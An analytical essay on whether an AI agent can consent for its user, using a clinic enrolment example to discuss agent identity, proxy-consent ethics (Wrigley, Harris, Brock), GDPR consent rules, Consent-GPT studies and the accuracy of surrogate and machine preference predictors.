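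The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has since amended its complaint. It alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity told the appeal court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The appeal depended on how the system worked, so a different account of the facts could lead to a different result. In December a federal judge threw out part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

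Even if Perplexity eventually wins, the case will not settle what Ana's agent may agree to. Her instruction determines what the agent may do in her name. Whether the clinic has to let the agent in is a separate question, and letting it in does not tell the clinic what she authorised.

### Proof of authority

The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to signal to Amazon when a customer had switched on the assistant. Amazon could have used the signal to block the assistant, so developers have a reason to hide their agents. But a counterparty can't check an agent's authority without knowing that the agent is there. Pattison and colleagues propose a bargain in which agents identify themselves and their users, and platforms disclose what they block and why. If a person could have visited anonymously, her agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.

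The technical components for recording delegated authority exist. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent. If agents used them, the clinic's logs would show who granted the authority and which agent used it. At present, such logs often look the same as if Ana had clicked herself.

The EU is also adding a way to state the limits of an agent's authority. Under its revised digital identity rules, known as eIDAS 2, a person's digital wallet can hold an attestation such as Rida's example, "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A merchant can verify the attestation online and may not reject it merely because it is electronic. The system is coming into use only gradually.

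A spending cap is easy to state and check. It is much harder to write an attestation that shows whether "enrol me" covers an arbitration clause. The clinic could require the attestation to mention arbitration by name, but then Ana would have to think about arbitration before sending the agent, which is what she was using the agent to avoid.

### Medical surrogates

Doctors turn to a surrogate when a patient can't decide for herself. If the surrogate didn't decide, somebody with less connection to the patient would have to. The ethicist Anthony Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, accordingly treats the need to consent for another person as depending on whether that person is still autonomous. Ana is autonomous and has her phone with her, so her agent could message her.

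An existing standard makes this fairly easy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes how it lets an agent send an approval request to the user's phone and continue with other parts of the task until she answers. Ana's agent could book her first appointment and leave the trial form until she answers.

Pattison and colleagues say that surrogates serve patients where deciding directly is "impossible or impracticable". The word "impracticable" may help their argument, because it is impracticable for most people to read all the terms they are asked to accept. That supports delegating request (a), but it gives much weaker support for delegating request (d), because few people join more than one or two device trials in a lifetime, and Ana can find the time for this one.

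In another respect, the comparison is unfair to AI agents. An unconscious patient can't dismiss a surrogate who is getting things wrong, and a surrogate who guesses badly, as relatives often do, may never hear about it from the patient. Ana can narrow her agent's instructions or cancel them. An accountant may therefore be a better comparison, since competent people appoint accountants and can reject what they propose. But the comparison holds only if Ana finds out what the agent has proposed before the clinic acts on it. Accountants also have a narrower role, and few people would expect theirs to sign them up for a medical device.

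### Wrigley's dilemma

In *Moral authority and proxy decision-making*, Wrigley (2015) asks why anyone should respect a proxy's decision. The usual answer is that the proxy's authority extends the patient's own right to decide. On this view, doctors must respect a patient's refusal of treatment even if they think it foolish, so they must also respect her proxy's refusal once she can no longer speak for herself. Wrigley argues that this answer faces a dilemma.

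Suppose first that a proxy's decision lacks the authority that the patient's own decision would have had. Then doctors have no duty to follow it just because the proxy made it. They may treat her as an adviser, weighing what she says with everything else and overruling her for the patient's good. That would disappoint a patient with unusual wishes who appointed her to insist on them.

Now suppose that the proxy's decision does have that authority. Wrigley sets out the consequence in eight steps, which come to roughly this:

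1. We respect a person's decisions about herself, including her decision to appoint a proxy.
2. So we should treat the proxy's decisions about her as if they were her own.
3. One thing she could have decided is who should decide for her.
4. So the proxy can decide that too, by appointing a second proxy.
5. The second proxy can appoint a third on the same grounds, and so on without end.

Wrigley imagines a proxy who learns that his own mind is failing and appoints someone to decide for both himself and the patient he represents. The proxy may do this conscientiously, because he thinks the patient would have wanted it. But the new decision-maker may be someone she doesn't know or wouldn't agree with, and it is hard to call that person's decisions an extension of her autonomy.

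The natural reply is that the patient can forbid her proxy to pass on authority. She can authorise only one named person, or let her proxy decide about treatment but not about who decides. Wrigley answers that such a proxy has less authority than the patient had, which leads back to the first half of the dilemma. A written instruction such as "no one is to resuscitate me" avoids the problem, but only because it involves no proxy.

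Wrigley's answer seems too quick. If you lend a friend your house key and tell him not to copy it, he has fewer powers over the house than you do, but it doesn't follow that your neighbours may turn him away. They should let him in because you decided he could come in, and you also decided that he couldn't copy the key. Likewise, a patient who sets a limit on her proxy is exercising her own autonomy.

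Wrigley could respond that you yourself decided to let this friend in, whereas a proxy makes decisions the patient never made. That difference is real, but it is as much a problem for the first proxy as for the second, so a ban on further proxies neither causes the problem nor makes it worse.

### Agents that call other agents

Wrigley thought that chains of proxies might rarely arise in practice, but they could become common with AI agents. Ana's agent might pass the clinic's paperwork to another agent that specialises in medical forms, which might consult a third about insurance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists such chains among the unsolved problems because there is no clear mechanism for narrowing the authority each time one agent hands a task to another.

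Ana could forbid her agent to pass its authority on (*sub-delegation*). On Wrigley's reasoning, the agent's decisions would then lack the full authority of her own, but this matters less for Ana than for an incapacitated patient. Doctors who overrule the patient's proxy are deciding for the patient, but a clinic that doubts the authority of Ana's agent can treat its answer as provisional and ask her to decide.

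If the clinic checks everything with Ana, she has to do the paperwork she had delegated to the agent. If it checks nothing and treats the agent's "yes" as good evidence of what she wants, it is in the position of Katya, the neighbour who correctly worked out that the porch owner would have agreed. That may be enough for the terms of service, since contract law protects reasonable reliance as well as people's choices, but it isn't enough for the trial, where the clinic needs Ana's permission.

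A ban on sub-delegation is also hard to define. An agent that looks up prices on a comparison site has not delegated any authority, but one that asks a legal agent whether to accept the arbitration clause, and then does whatever that agent recommends, has in effect delegated the decision, even if it clicks the button itself. To be of much use, the ban would have to cover the second case, which the clinic can't detect. Such a ban also wouldn't stop the developer from replacing the model behind Ana's agent overnight. A different system would then be deciding for her, even though no agent had delegated anything.

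Passing limits on with the task would solve part of the problem. Wrigley points out that a proxy with a narrow remit could pass on authority only within that remit. An instruction to "accept the clinic's standard terms" could never give an agent authority over the trial, however many agents it passed through. Ana would still have no say in who those agents were, and if one of them misread a clause, she might struggle to find out which.

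### Who owes the duties

Agency law assumes a representative who can owe duties and be held responsible for breaking them. Software is not a legal person, so it can't do either, and it can't accept the mandate that Rida says it acts under. If a human representative claims powers she doesn't have, the counterparty can often sue her for the resulting loss. But if Ana's agent does the same, the clinic can't hold Ana to the deal and has no representative to sue, so it must bear the loss or find a company to pursue.

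Defenders of this view could argue that an agent can bind someone without being able to owe her anything. A parent who sends a small child to buy milk on the family's account has to pay for it, although nobody would hold the child legally responsible for buying the wrong kind. Courts could similarly use the rules on authority to decide when an AI agent binds Ana, without claiming that it owes her loyalty.

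That saves only part of the view. People can reasonably let a representative use her own judgment because she has a duty to use it loyally and carefully. Without those duties, there would be limits on what Ana's agent could commit her to, but nobody would be accountable to her for the decisions it made within those limits.

The company that supplies the agent is the obvious candidate to owe the duties, but so far the large developers have not voluntarily accepted them. Loyal Agents, a Stanford initiative, reviewed four developers' terms in April 2026. OpenAI's agreement for business customers describes the two sides as independent contractors and not "legal partners or agents". xAI's enterprise terms also deny any agency relationship.

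The reviewers found no such clause in the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. But none of the companies accepts a duty of loyalty in those terms, and they shift risk to the user in other ways. Google, for example, caps its liability at $200 or twelve months of fees, whichever is greater. xAI's consumer terms prohibit using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety, legal rights or well-being, so a user whose Grok-based agent enrolled her in a device trial might herself have broken the terms.

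A clause denying agency doesn't settle whether Ana's agent can bind her to the clinic, because it governs her relationship with the developer and the clinic never agreed to it. The clause matters more if she wants compensation from the developer because the agent was careless with her data or shared it for someone else's benefit. Loyal Agents proposes that firms that build agents on these models accept defined duties of loyalty, care and obedience in their own customer agreements. They can do this even if the model's developer accepts none.

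## The view that some consent must be given in person

Suppose a company did accept duties of loyalty and care towards Ana, and its agent never exceeded its instructions. Some people would still deny that the agent can agree to a brain-stimulation trial for her. They think certain kinds of consent serve their purpose only if the person gives them herself, so Ana can't delegate them, however good the agent is. They usually mean consent about someone's body, intimate life or personal data. Consent is given "in person" if Ana makes the decision herself, even if she only taps a button on her phone.

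### Why it could matter who agrees

Kissing is an easy case. Ana can ask a friend to order her lunch or sell her car, but the friend can't give a stranger permission to kiss her, even if the friend knows exactly what Ana likes and Ana has signed a note leaving the decision to the friend. If she turns her head away when the stranger leans in, he has to stop. Being able to refuse at that moment protects her, and she would lose that protection if somebody else's earlier "yes" settled the matter.

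The bioethicist John Harris offers a more general reason in *Consent and end of life decisions* (2003), which bases the importance of consent on autonomy. People make their lives their own by choosing, and their choices help to form their characters. Someone who consents to another person's plan makes it part of her own, and without her consent she would be a mere instrument of it. If Harris is right, an agent's loyalty doesn't solve the problem. It may ensure that the trial is good for Ana, but she still hasn't made the trial part of her plans.

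The obvious objection is that people can choose to let others choose. Someone might let a friend pick her tattoo, and the result would still reflect who she is. But she consents to the tattooing herself, since she knows she is getting a tattoo, sits down in the chair, and can get up again. So people who hold this view can accept that Ana leaves many decisions to her agent, provided that she personally agrees to whatever would wrong her without her consent.

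With personal data, the argument is about control over what others know. Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz (2021), Bavaria's data protection commissioner, describes consent as first of all an instrument of self-determination, since individuals know best what should happen to their data, but concedes that people sign or click very quickly. *Whitepaper Einwilligung*, a German white paper, calls consent the foremost expression of self-determination over information, but points out that it is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows firms to process data. A shop, for example, can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel without asking for consent. The argument therefore covers only cases where a firm relies on consent.

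### The GDPR's conditions

Suppose the clinic is in the EU and relies on Ana's consent for request (b), to share her health data with its partners. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject is the person the data are about, here Ana, who must express her wishes through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Articles 7 and 9 add conditions. An agent can help with some of these more easily than with others.

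Whether consent is *freely given* depends mostly on what the clinic offers. According to *Die Einwilligung nach der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2018), a non-binding guide for public bodies from the Bayerischer Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz, the person must have a real choice and be able to refuse without suffering for it. Under Article 7(4), consent is also less likely to count as freely given if a firm makes its service conditional on data it doesn't need. If the clinic won't treat Ana unless she shares her data with its partners, an agent can't make her choice free by clicking for her. It may be better than she is at finding the "reject" button on a badly designed page, because it doesn't get tired of looking.

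The requirement that consent be *specific* is harder to meet. The Bavarian commissioner holds that the GDPR allows no blank consents, so consent can't cover processing that was unforeseeable when the person gave it. IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, wants a separate opt-in for each purpose. Ana's agent can tick a separate box for each purpose, but Ana has only said "enrol me". If that instruction counts as her consent, it is close to a blank one. Treating the agent's click as the consent would make it specific enough, but the click may not reflect what Ana wants. Whether a standing authorisation could be specific enough is a larger question, since people sometimes decide a class of cases in advance.

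For consent to be *informed*, the person must at least know who will process her data and for what purpose. An agent can find this out faster than Ana can, and could tell her in two lines. It's less clear whether it's enough for only the agent to know. It might not be, because according to IDPC, information also enables people to exercise their rights later. Ana can't object to what the clinic's partners do with her sleep records if she doesn't know they have them. Even if Ana's agent is clever, the clinic isn't entitled to explain less to her. Rida argues that the law can't demand expertise from a consumer just because an AI system assists her.

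Under the GDPR, consent must be an *unambiguous* sign of Ana's wishes, so it isn't enough that her agent clearly ticked the box. The Bavarian commissioner accepts a box that the person ticks herself, but rejects a pre-ticked box that she leaves alone. An agent that accepts data requests by default looks rather like the pre-ticked box, because if Ana never changed the setting, whoever designed it made the choice for her.

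For health data, Article 9 requires *explicit* consent, which the Bavarian commissioner reads as ruling out consent implied by conduct. Ana's instruction implies at most that the clinic may use her data to treat her, and it doesn't explicitly cover sharing with partners. She could tell the agent "you may share my sleep data with the clinic's research partners", but then she would have made most of the decision herself. EU countries may also have laws under which consent doesn't lift the ban on processing such data, in which case it wouldn't matter who gave it.

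Under Article 7(1), as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 7 GDPR Conditions for consent*, the clinic must be able to show that "the data subject has consented". A log of the agent's click proves that something with access to Ana's account agreed, but not that Ana did.

Agents seem most useful for withdrawing consent, which must be as easy as giving it. Ana could say "stop sharing my data" and have the agent find the right page on every site that holds it. But she has to know there is consent to withdraw. Withdrawal also doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if the partners used her data for a month before she found out, she can't undo that use.

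Together, the conditions let agents take part in the process but make it hard for an agent to turn a general instruction into valid consent to share health data. The hardest requirements to meet are that consent be specific and explicit, which both concern what Ana herself decided.

### Whether a representative could give it

German writers disagree about whether a person can give data protection consent through a representative. The dispute is partly about what kind of act consent is. If it is a legal declaration, or something close to one, the Civil Code's general rules on representation can apply, and Ana could appoint someone to agree to data sharing much as she could appoint someone to rent a flat. Writers who reject representation regard consent as *höchstpersönlich*, so personal that only the individual concerned can give it, because it exercises her basic right to decide about her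 own information.

The text of the GDPR can be read either to require consent in person or to allow delegation. It defines consent in terms of the data subject's own wishes. It also expressly lets parents consent for young children who use online services, and lets people mandate a non-profit body to bring complaints for them. One can infer that the drafters mentioned representation where they wanted it and otherwise excluded it. But laws routinely require a buyer to sign or a tenant to give notice, and are not meant to stop a lawyer from doing so for them. The wording seems to me to support delegation at least as naturally, though the purpose of the rule favours requiring consent in person.

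German law also distinguishes a representative, who makes a declaration in another person's name, from a messenger, who delivers a declaration that the other person has already made. Someone who rejects representation can still accept a messenger, so the dispute affects an agent that judges for itself whether the partners are acceptable, but not one that only sends off a form Ana has already decided on.

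One compromise would allow representation only if the authorisation meets the same conditions as the consent. Ana would then have to know who would receive her data, and why, before she authorised anyone to agree for her. That would protect her, but it would leave little for the representative to decide.

### What regulators have said about agents

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, published a report on AI agents in January 2026, which Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes as early thoughts without detailed rules. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information even when an agent handles it. The ICO expects explicit consent for sensitive data to be hard to achieve unless people have a genuine choice, for example if they can use the service properly without handing over that data.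 It adds that the complicated flow of data through these systems makes it harder to remove people's information when they withdraw consent.

These warnings concern organisations that deploy agents and need consent from the people whose data they process. They apply most directly to the consent Ana gives to her agent's provider, and only indirectly to the consent her agent gives to the clinic.

Another chapter, the ICO's *Innovation opportunities*, comes closer to the second. The regulator would like to see agents that interpret privacy policies and cookie statements and compare them with their users' preferences. In a survey it commissioned, two in five UK adults said they never read cookie policies or settings, so it thinks an agent could protect their information more carefully than they do. It does not say that the agent may then consent, so someone who believes that consent must be personal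 could welcome every task the ICO lists.

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, followed in February 2026 with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. It too addresses organisations that use agents to process data, which in this example are the clinic and the agent's provider.

### Why doctors ask the patient

English law lets people appoint someone to make health decisions for them, but the appointee can do so only once the person who appointed them has lost the capacity to decide. Until then the doctor asks the patient, even if her husband is in the waiting room and knows her views.

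A patient who can decide doesn't need a surrogate, and the conversation with the doctor matters. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) explains that British doctors must discuss the risks that matter to the particular patient, given her circumstances and values. A slight risk of numb fingers may not bother most people, but it could be decisive for a violinist. An agent that knew the violinist well might mention that she plays, but it couldn't notice for her that hearing the risk described has frightened her.

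A human proxy can't override a patient's refusal to take part in research, even if the patient lacks the capacity to consent. *Informed Consent Procedure for Research Including Patients with Parkinson's Disease* describes the process. A physician, ideally not the one running the study, first assesses the patient's capacity. Her legal representative may consent for her only if her capacity is insufficient and there is a reasonable expectation that she will benefit. If she actively refuses, researchers can't include her, whatever the representative has said.

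Proxies also face limits in trials. According to *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, the Declaration of Helsinki permits research on people who can't consent only if it is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden. The American College of Physicians has also said that surrogates shouldn't consent to non-therapeutic research with more than minimal risk.

A lawful human proxy may not enter an unconscious patient in a risky trial, but it doesn't follow that Ana's software can't enter Ana. The rules protect people who can't protect themselves, and a competent adult may volunteer for risks that nobody could impose on her. Perhaps she could also authorise someone else to volunteer her. The Alzheimer's Association makes an exception close to this for people who signed an advance directive about research while they were still competent. But those people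 had themselves considered taking part in research, and Ana never has.

### Harris's argument that proxy consent is a fiction

Harris thinks that even when a proxy is appropriate, people misdescribe what happens. Under the common law, consent makes a doctor's touch lawful. Since many patients can't consent, courts and doctors came to speak of "proxy consent", "presumed consent", "substituted judgment" and even "retrospective consent". He thinks these are all fictions that justify nothing, and he quotes Jeremy Bentham, who likened legal fiction in justice to swindling in trade.

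He argues that when consent matters and the patient can give it, the doctor must get it from her. If she can't, no weaker substitute will do, and the doctor must justify the treatment by her best interests instead. It is right to set an unconscious woman's broken leg because leaving it would harm her, and it doesn't matter what she would have said or what her sister did say.

In support, Harris points out that nobody presumes consent to things that are bad for the patient, even when she clearly would have agreed. Some people strongly want a surgeon to remove a healthy limb, but if such a person were unconscious, doctors wouldn't normally remove it just because she would have said yes. This suggests that people presume consent based on whether they think the treatment would benefit the patient.

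The example is less decisive than Harris suggests, because many doctors wouldn't remove the limb even if the patient were awake and asking. Consent permits a treatment without obliging anyone to provide it. A better test would be a harmless treatment the patient would have hated, such as a blood transfusion for someone whose religion forbids it. Harris accepts that doctors must respect an advance refusal. But if the patient left no refusal and her sister reports her beliefs, most people would think the report matters. The report may be only evidence of her wishes and not consent, but then her wishes seem to matter as well as her interests.

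Wrigley (2007) likewise argues in *Proxy consent* that health proxies appointed under the English statute end up making a paternalistic judgment about the patient's best interests, so he regards them as only advisers.

The first part of Harris's argument matters most for Ana. She is awake and can answer, so the clinic has to ask her and can't rely on a judgment of her best interests instead. Defenders of delegated consent could reply that Harris has in mind patients who chose nobody, or who can no longer choose, while Ana appointed her agent and can dismiss it. That does take her case outside his main examples. But she chose the agent to help with enrolment, and its defenders would need another argument to show that this covers consent to a device on her head. If she had said "you decide whether I join device trials", the reply would be much stronger, and the remaining disagreement would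 be about whether a person can make a plan her own without knowing what it is.

Like Levinson and Pozen, Harris distinguishes consent from acquiescence. A doctor who asks a small child's permission but would go ahead anyway is being kind, and perhaps teaching the child to make decisions, but isn't obtaining consent. If the clinic fits Ana with the device because her agent signed the form, and she sits still because she assumes it is part of the treatment, she has likewise acquiesced without consenting to a trial.

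### Chatbots that ask for consent

Ana's case is easily confused with its reverse, in which the clinician delegates the task of seeking consent and the patient still gives it. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient, Jane, who wants her fallopian tubes tied. In the weeks before the operation, an app explains it and answers her questions. Her doctor receives a transcript, and confirms the information and her consent on the day of the operation.

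The proposal is more attractive because existing practice is poor. Surgeons often leave junior doctors to obtain consent. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. A chatbot can be available to patients for longer than a doctor can. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which patients who could ask questions of GPT-3.0, an early language model, understood the risks of a heart examination better than those who had only the usual talk with a physician. The two groups were about equally satisfied.

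British guidance permits this kind of delegation between doctors, but the treating doctor remains responsible for making sure that the patient was informed and agreed. By contrast, in *Shinal v. Toms*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a neurosurgeon hadn't obtained valid consent because he had left part of the explaining to his assistant.

Allen and colleagues showed 376 people in the UK the same written conversation about gallbladder surgery. Each was told that the patient, Robin, had spoken with the surgeon, a junior doctor or the Consent-GPT app. Participants rated whether Robin's consent was meaningful, sufficient and proper. In the surgeon group, 86% strongly agreed that it was valid, compared with 89% for the junior doctor and 63% for the app. Another 25% of the app group somewhat agreed. Allen, Wilkinson and colleagues had found a similar gap in an earlier survey of 269 people,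 reported in *Consent-GPT*, in which 96% regarded consent through a junior doctor as valid and 81% regarded consent through the app as valid.

The newer comparison gave the app a slight advantage, because participants read that Robin could use it for two weeks, whereas the doctors had ten minutes on the morning of the operation. People still trusted the app's result less and were less satisfied with the process. In the app group, 45% strongly agreed that they would have been happy with it, compared with 89% for the surgeon.

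But in every version Robin signed the form and the surgeon checked it, so we can't tell from the results how people would judge a form signed by Robin's own agent. They might judge it more harshly, since some had doubts even when a machine had only done the explaining. The two arrangements could also be combined. Ana's agent might answer the clinic's chatbot and leave a transcript full of sensible questions, even though Ana had learned nothing about the device.

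### Wills, votes and weddings

The law requires people to do some other acts themselves. The English statute on mental capacity doesn't let anyone consent to marriage or sex, or vote, on behalf of a person who lacks the capacity to do so. German law requires people to make their wills personally and doesn't let them have someone else decide who inherits. German voters must also cast their own votes.

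Most of these rules have exceptions somewhere. In England, someone else may sign a will if the person making it is present and tells them to sign, and a court can make a will for someone who has lost capacity. British and French voters can appoint a proxy. Montana lets a couple marry with stand-ins for both partners if either partner is on active military duty or lives in the state.

Many of the exceptions allow a stand-in to deliver a decision but not to make it. Under the Catholic Church's rules on proxy marriage, for example, the absent party must name the person she wants to marry, and the proxy can't pass the job to anyone else. If she changes her mind before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if neither the proxy nor the groom knew. Commercial law would often protect the groom because he relied on what he was told, but the Church's rules give more weight to whether she was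 actually willing.

Proxy voting is looser. A British voter can tell her proxy whom to vote for or leave the choice to him, and because the ballot is secret, she may never find out how he voted. The court-made will is a different sort of exception, because someone else decides on behalf of a person who can't.

### What the personal acts have in common

Irreversibility doesn't explain the list very well. Ana can authorise a lawyer to sell her house, which she may never get back, but in Germany she can't authorise him to make her will, even though she could revoke it the next day. Intimacy explains sex, marriage and surgery, but not voting. It would also wrongly include collecting a prescription, which people happily send an assistant to do.

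The need for present willingness explains both the kiss and the proxy wedding. Since a surgery patient is unconscious when the surgeon cuts, the requirement must be that she can change her mind for as long as she is able to. Present willingness doesn't explain wills, which take effect when the person no longer has any wishes. A better explanation for wills and votes is that they exist to record a particular person's judgment. A will in which a lawyer had chosen the heirs could still distribute property, but it wouldn't record what the dead person wanted.

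At least two principles are probably involved. Some acts must be done in person because they affect someone who must be able to stop them, and others because their whole purpose is to express the person's own judgment.

Neither gives Ana much reason to accept the clinic's terms of service herself. Request (a) is about money and where to take a dispute, and people often leave such matters to lawyers. An arbitration clause may be unfair, but it wouldn't be any fairer if she accepted it herself.

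Request (b) is the hardest of the four. Sharing a file isn't like touching someone, and a human assistant may send out a person's medical records on request without wronging her. But a human assistant to Ana would know which records to send and to whom. The GDPR's demand for explicit consent makes sense as a way to have Ana make that decision herself, and one short question on her phone could do that. Demanding her personal attention for every cookie banner would make much less sense. People who want consent to be personal because they value self-determination should worry about such demands, because someone who has to answer fifty requests a day soon stops making a real decision about any of them.

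For request (c), it makes little difference whether Ana or her agent answers, because only her friends can consent to the use of their phone numbers.

The view clearly applies to request (d), because the device acts on Ana's body and she may want to stop halfway through a session. Her agent can still find out who runs the study, list the risks, check whether she meets the entry conditions and book a time to talk to the researchers, but it should leave the consent form for her.

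## The view that a correct prediction of the user's choice is enough

Leaving the trial's consent form to Ana protects her from joining a study she would have refused. If she would have signed anyway, it is less obvious what waiting for her achieves. Suppose her agent knows her so well that it accepts and refuses exactly what she would. Some people think a proxy's decision is legitimate to the extent that it matches what the person would have chosen, whoever or whatever the proxy is.

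The best argument for this view starts from the purpose of consent. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, divides self-determination into making a decision oneself and having it follow one's own preferences and values. If an agent predicts Ana's choice correctly, she doesn't make the decision herself, but it fully follows her preferences and values. Asking her might even produce a decision that follows them less well, because people who are tired of forms agree to things they would reject if they thought about them. And if the prediction was correct, Ana can't complain that she would have refused.

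The argument also explains why a relative might have no special claim to decide. If a patient hasn't named anyone, Brock thinks, relatives usually make the best surrogates because they know her best and care about her most. That reasoning favours a long-term partner over estranged relatives. It might also favour a model that had read ten years of Ana's messages over a sister who sees her at Christmas. The model would have the knowledge without the concern, but it also wouldn't have a sister's grief or her interest in the inheritance. (Its developer may have interests of its own.)

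### Substituted judgment and best interests

*Substituted judgment*, a standard from medicine and law, requires a proxy to decide as the represented person would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and a moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. Better prediction helps only with the counterfactual question. Someone could agree that a model correctly predicts what the patient would have chosen and still deny that this settles what to do.

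The main alternative is the *best-interests* standard, under which the proxy weighs the patient's interests and does what is best for her overall. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose 1990 book *Deciding for Others* shaped much of the later debate, tend to favour substituted judgment. In his article, Brock gives the usual order, in which proxies turn to best interests only if they can't work out what the patient would have wanted. Harris would go straight to best interests.

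The standards mostly agree, since most people want what is good for them. Brock gives an example where they may conflict. A man with dementia no longer recognises those close to him, but his life seems pleasant. He catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. Years ago he said he would want no life-sustaining treatment in this condition. Under substituted judgment, his surrogate should withhold the antibiotics, but his present interests favour giving them. Wrigley describes such conflicts using Ronald Dworkin's distinction between *experiential* interests, which concern how life feels now, and *critical* interests, which concern the values a person wanted her whole life to follow.

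An agent that served Ana's best interests might enter her in the device trial because it would probably help her sleep, even though she hates the idea. An agent that used substituted judgment would decline. People who say they want an agent that "acts for them" could mean either one.

### How well relatives predict

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. In each study, researchers described a hypothetical situation to a patient, for example a coma from which she was unlikely to wake, and asked whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. Her surrogate separately predicted her answer. The studies used 151 scenarios, most about life-saving treatment, and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates' predictions were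 correct about 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their wishes no more accurately than next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Having talked about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy either, and in several studies doctors did worse than surrogates. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But the evidence on this is mixed. One study of 50 pairs, included in the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, linked earlier discussion to higher accuracy. The review, which covers studies involving cognitive impairment, found a median accuracy of 71%.

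Some of these errors may occur because many relatives apparently decide what would be best for the patient instead of predicting what she would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences, and a review that found higher accuracy when researchers told relatives to use substituted judgment. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people want to respect a partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. So 68% may understate how well relatives know the patient, although it still describes how often their decisions would match her choice.

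In another respect, percentages like these overstate the surrogates' accuracy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs on four scenarios about strokes and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario agreement reached 96%, because nearly everybody wanted the clot-dissolving drug on offer. The researchers also calculated *kappa*, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Some writers may mean this when they say that surrogates do no better than chance, which would otherwise be a strange description of 68%.

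The same problem would arise with Ana's request (a). An agent that accepted all standard terms would make the choice that nearly all its users would have made without having any information about them.

Two of the stroke scenarios were about joining a clinical trial, the closest match to request (d) in any of these studies. For a standard randomised trial, surrogates and patients agreed 74% of the time, mainly because most patients would have refused and most surrogates predicted that. But surrogates correctly predicted the choice of only nine of the 43 patients who would have joined.

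### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule, based on surveys of what Americans generally want, that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and wouldn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

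If a rule that treats all Americans alike can predict a patient's choices as well as her family can, a better rule might outperform them. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a full proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys to record people's age, religion, education and other characteristics, along with their health, values, relevant experiences and choices in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would link these characteristics to the choices. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter her details and get a probability that she would want a given treatment.

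### Predicting from the patient's own records

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version built on a large language model and trained on material about one person. They call it the P4. It would work roughly like this:

1. With her permission, or her surrogate's if she can no longer give it, developers collect text by or about the patient. This could include emails, social media posts, health records, transcripts of talks with her doctors, and answers to questionnaires or to exercises that make her trade one value against another.
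2. They *fine-tune* a language model on the collection, which means training an existing model further so that its output reflects the new material. They can give medical answers more weight than shopping history by showing them to the model more times.
3. When a decision comes up, doctors or relatives ask the model what the patient would want. It predicts her choice of treatment, how she would want others to make the decision (for instance, how far to involve her family), and how certain she is and how strongly she feels about each.

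The proposal is to use the model as an aid to surrogates and doctors when patients can't speak for themselves, so it doesn't claim that a correct prediction is enough by itself. But an agent that handles somebody's email, calendar and shopping already has much of the material in step 1, and it could easily be used this way for people who can speak for themselves.

### Tests of the predictors

A team that included Starke and Jox, two critics of the P4, built the first machine-learning predictor. According to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the team used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used what a health record would probably contain, and a third added more about individual preferences.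 All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6% figure, because how impressive that figure is depends on how evenly participants were split on resuscitation.

These models learned from survey answers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they haven't yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their own language-model design. They take encouragement from a project in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

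That isn't the same as being right 85% of the time, though Earp and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, a simulation at this level would match 68% of them, which is the figure for human surrogates. (The questions were different, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good.)

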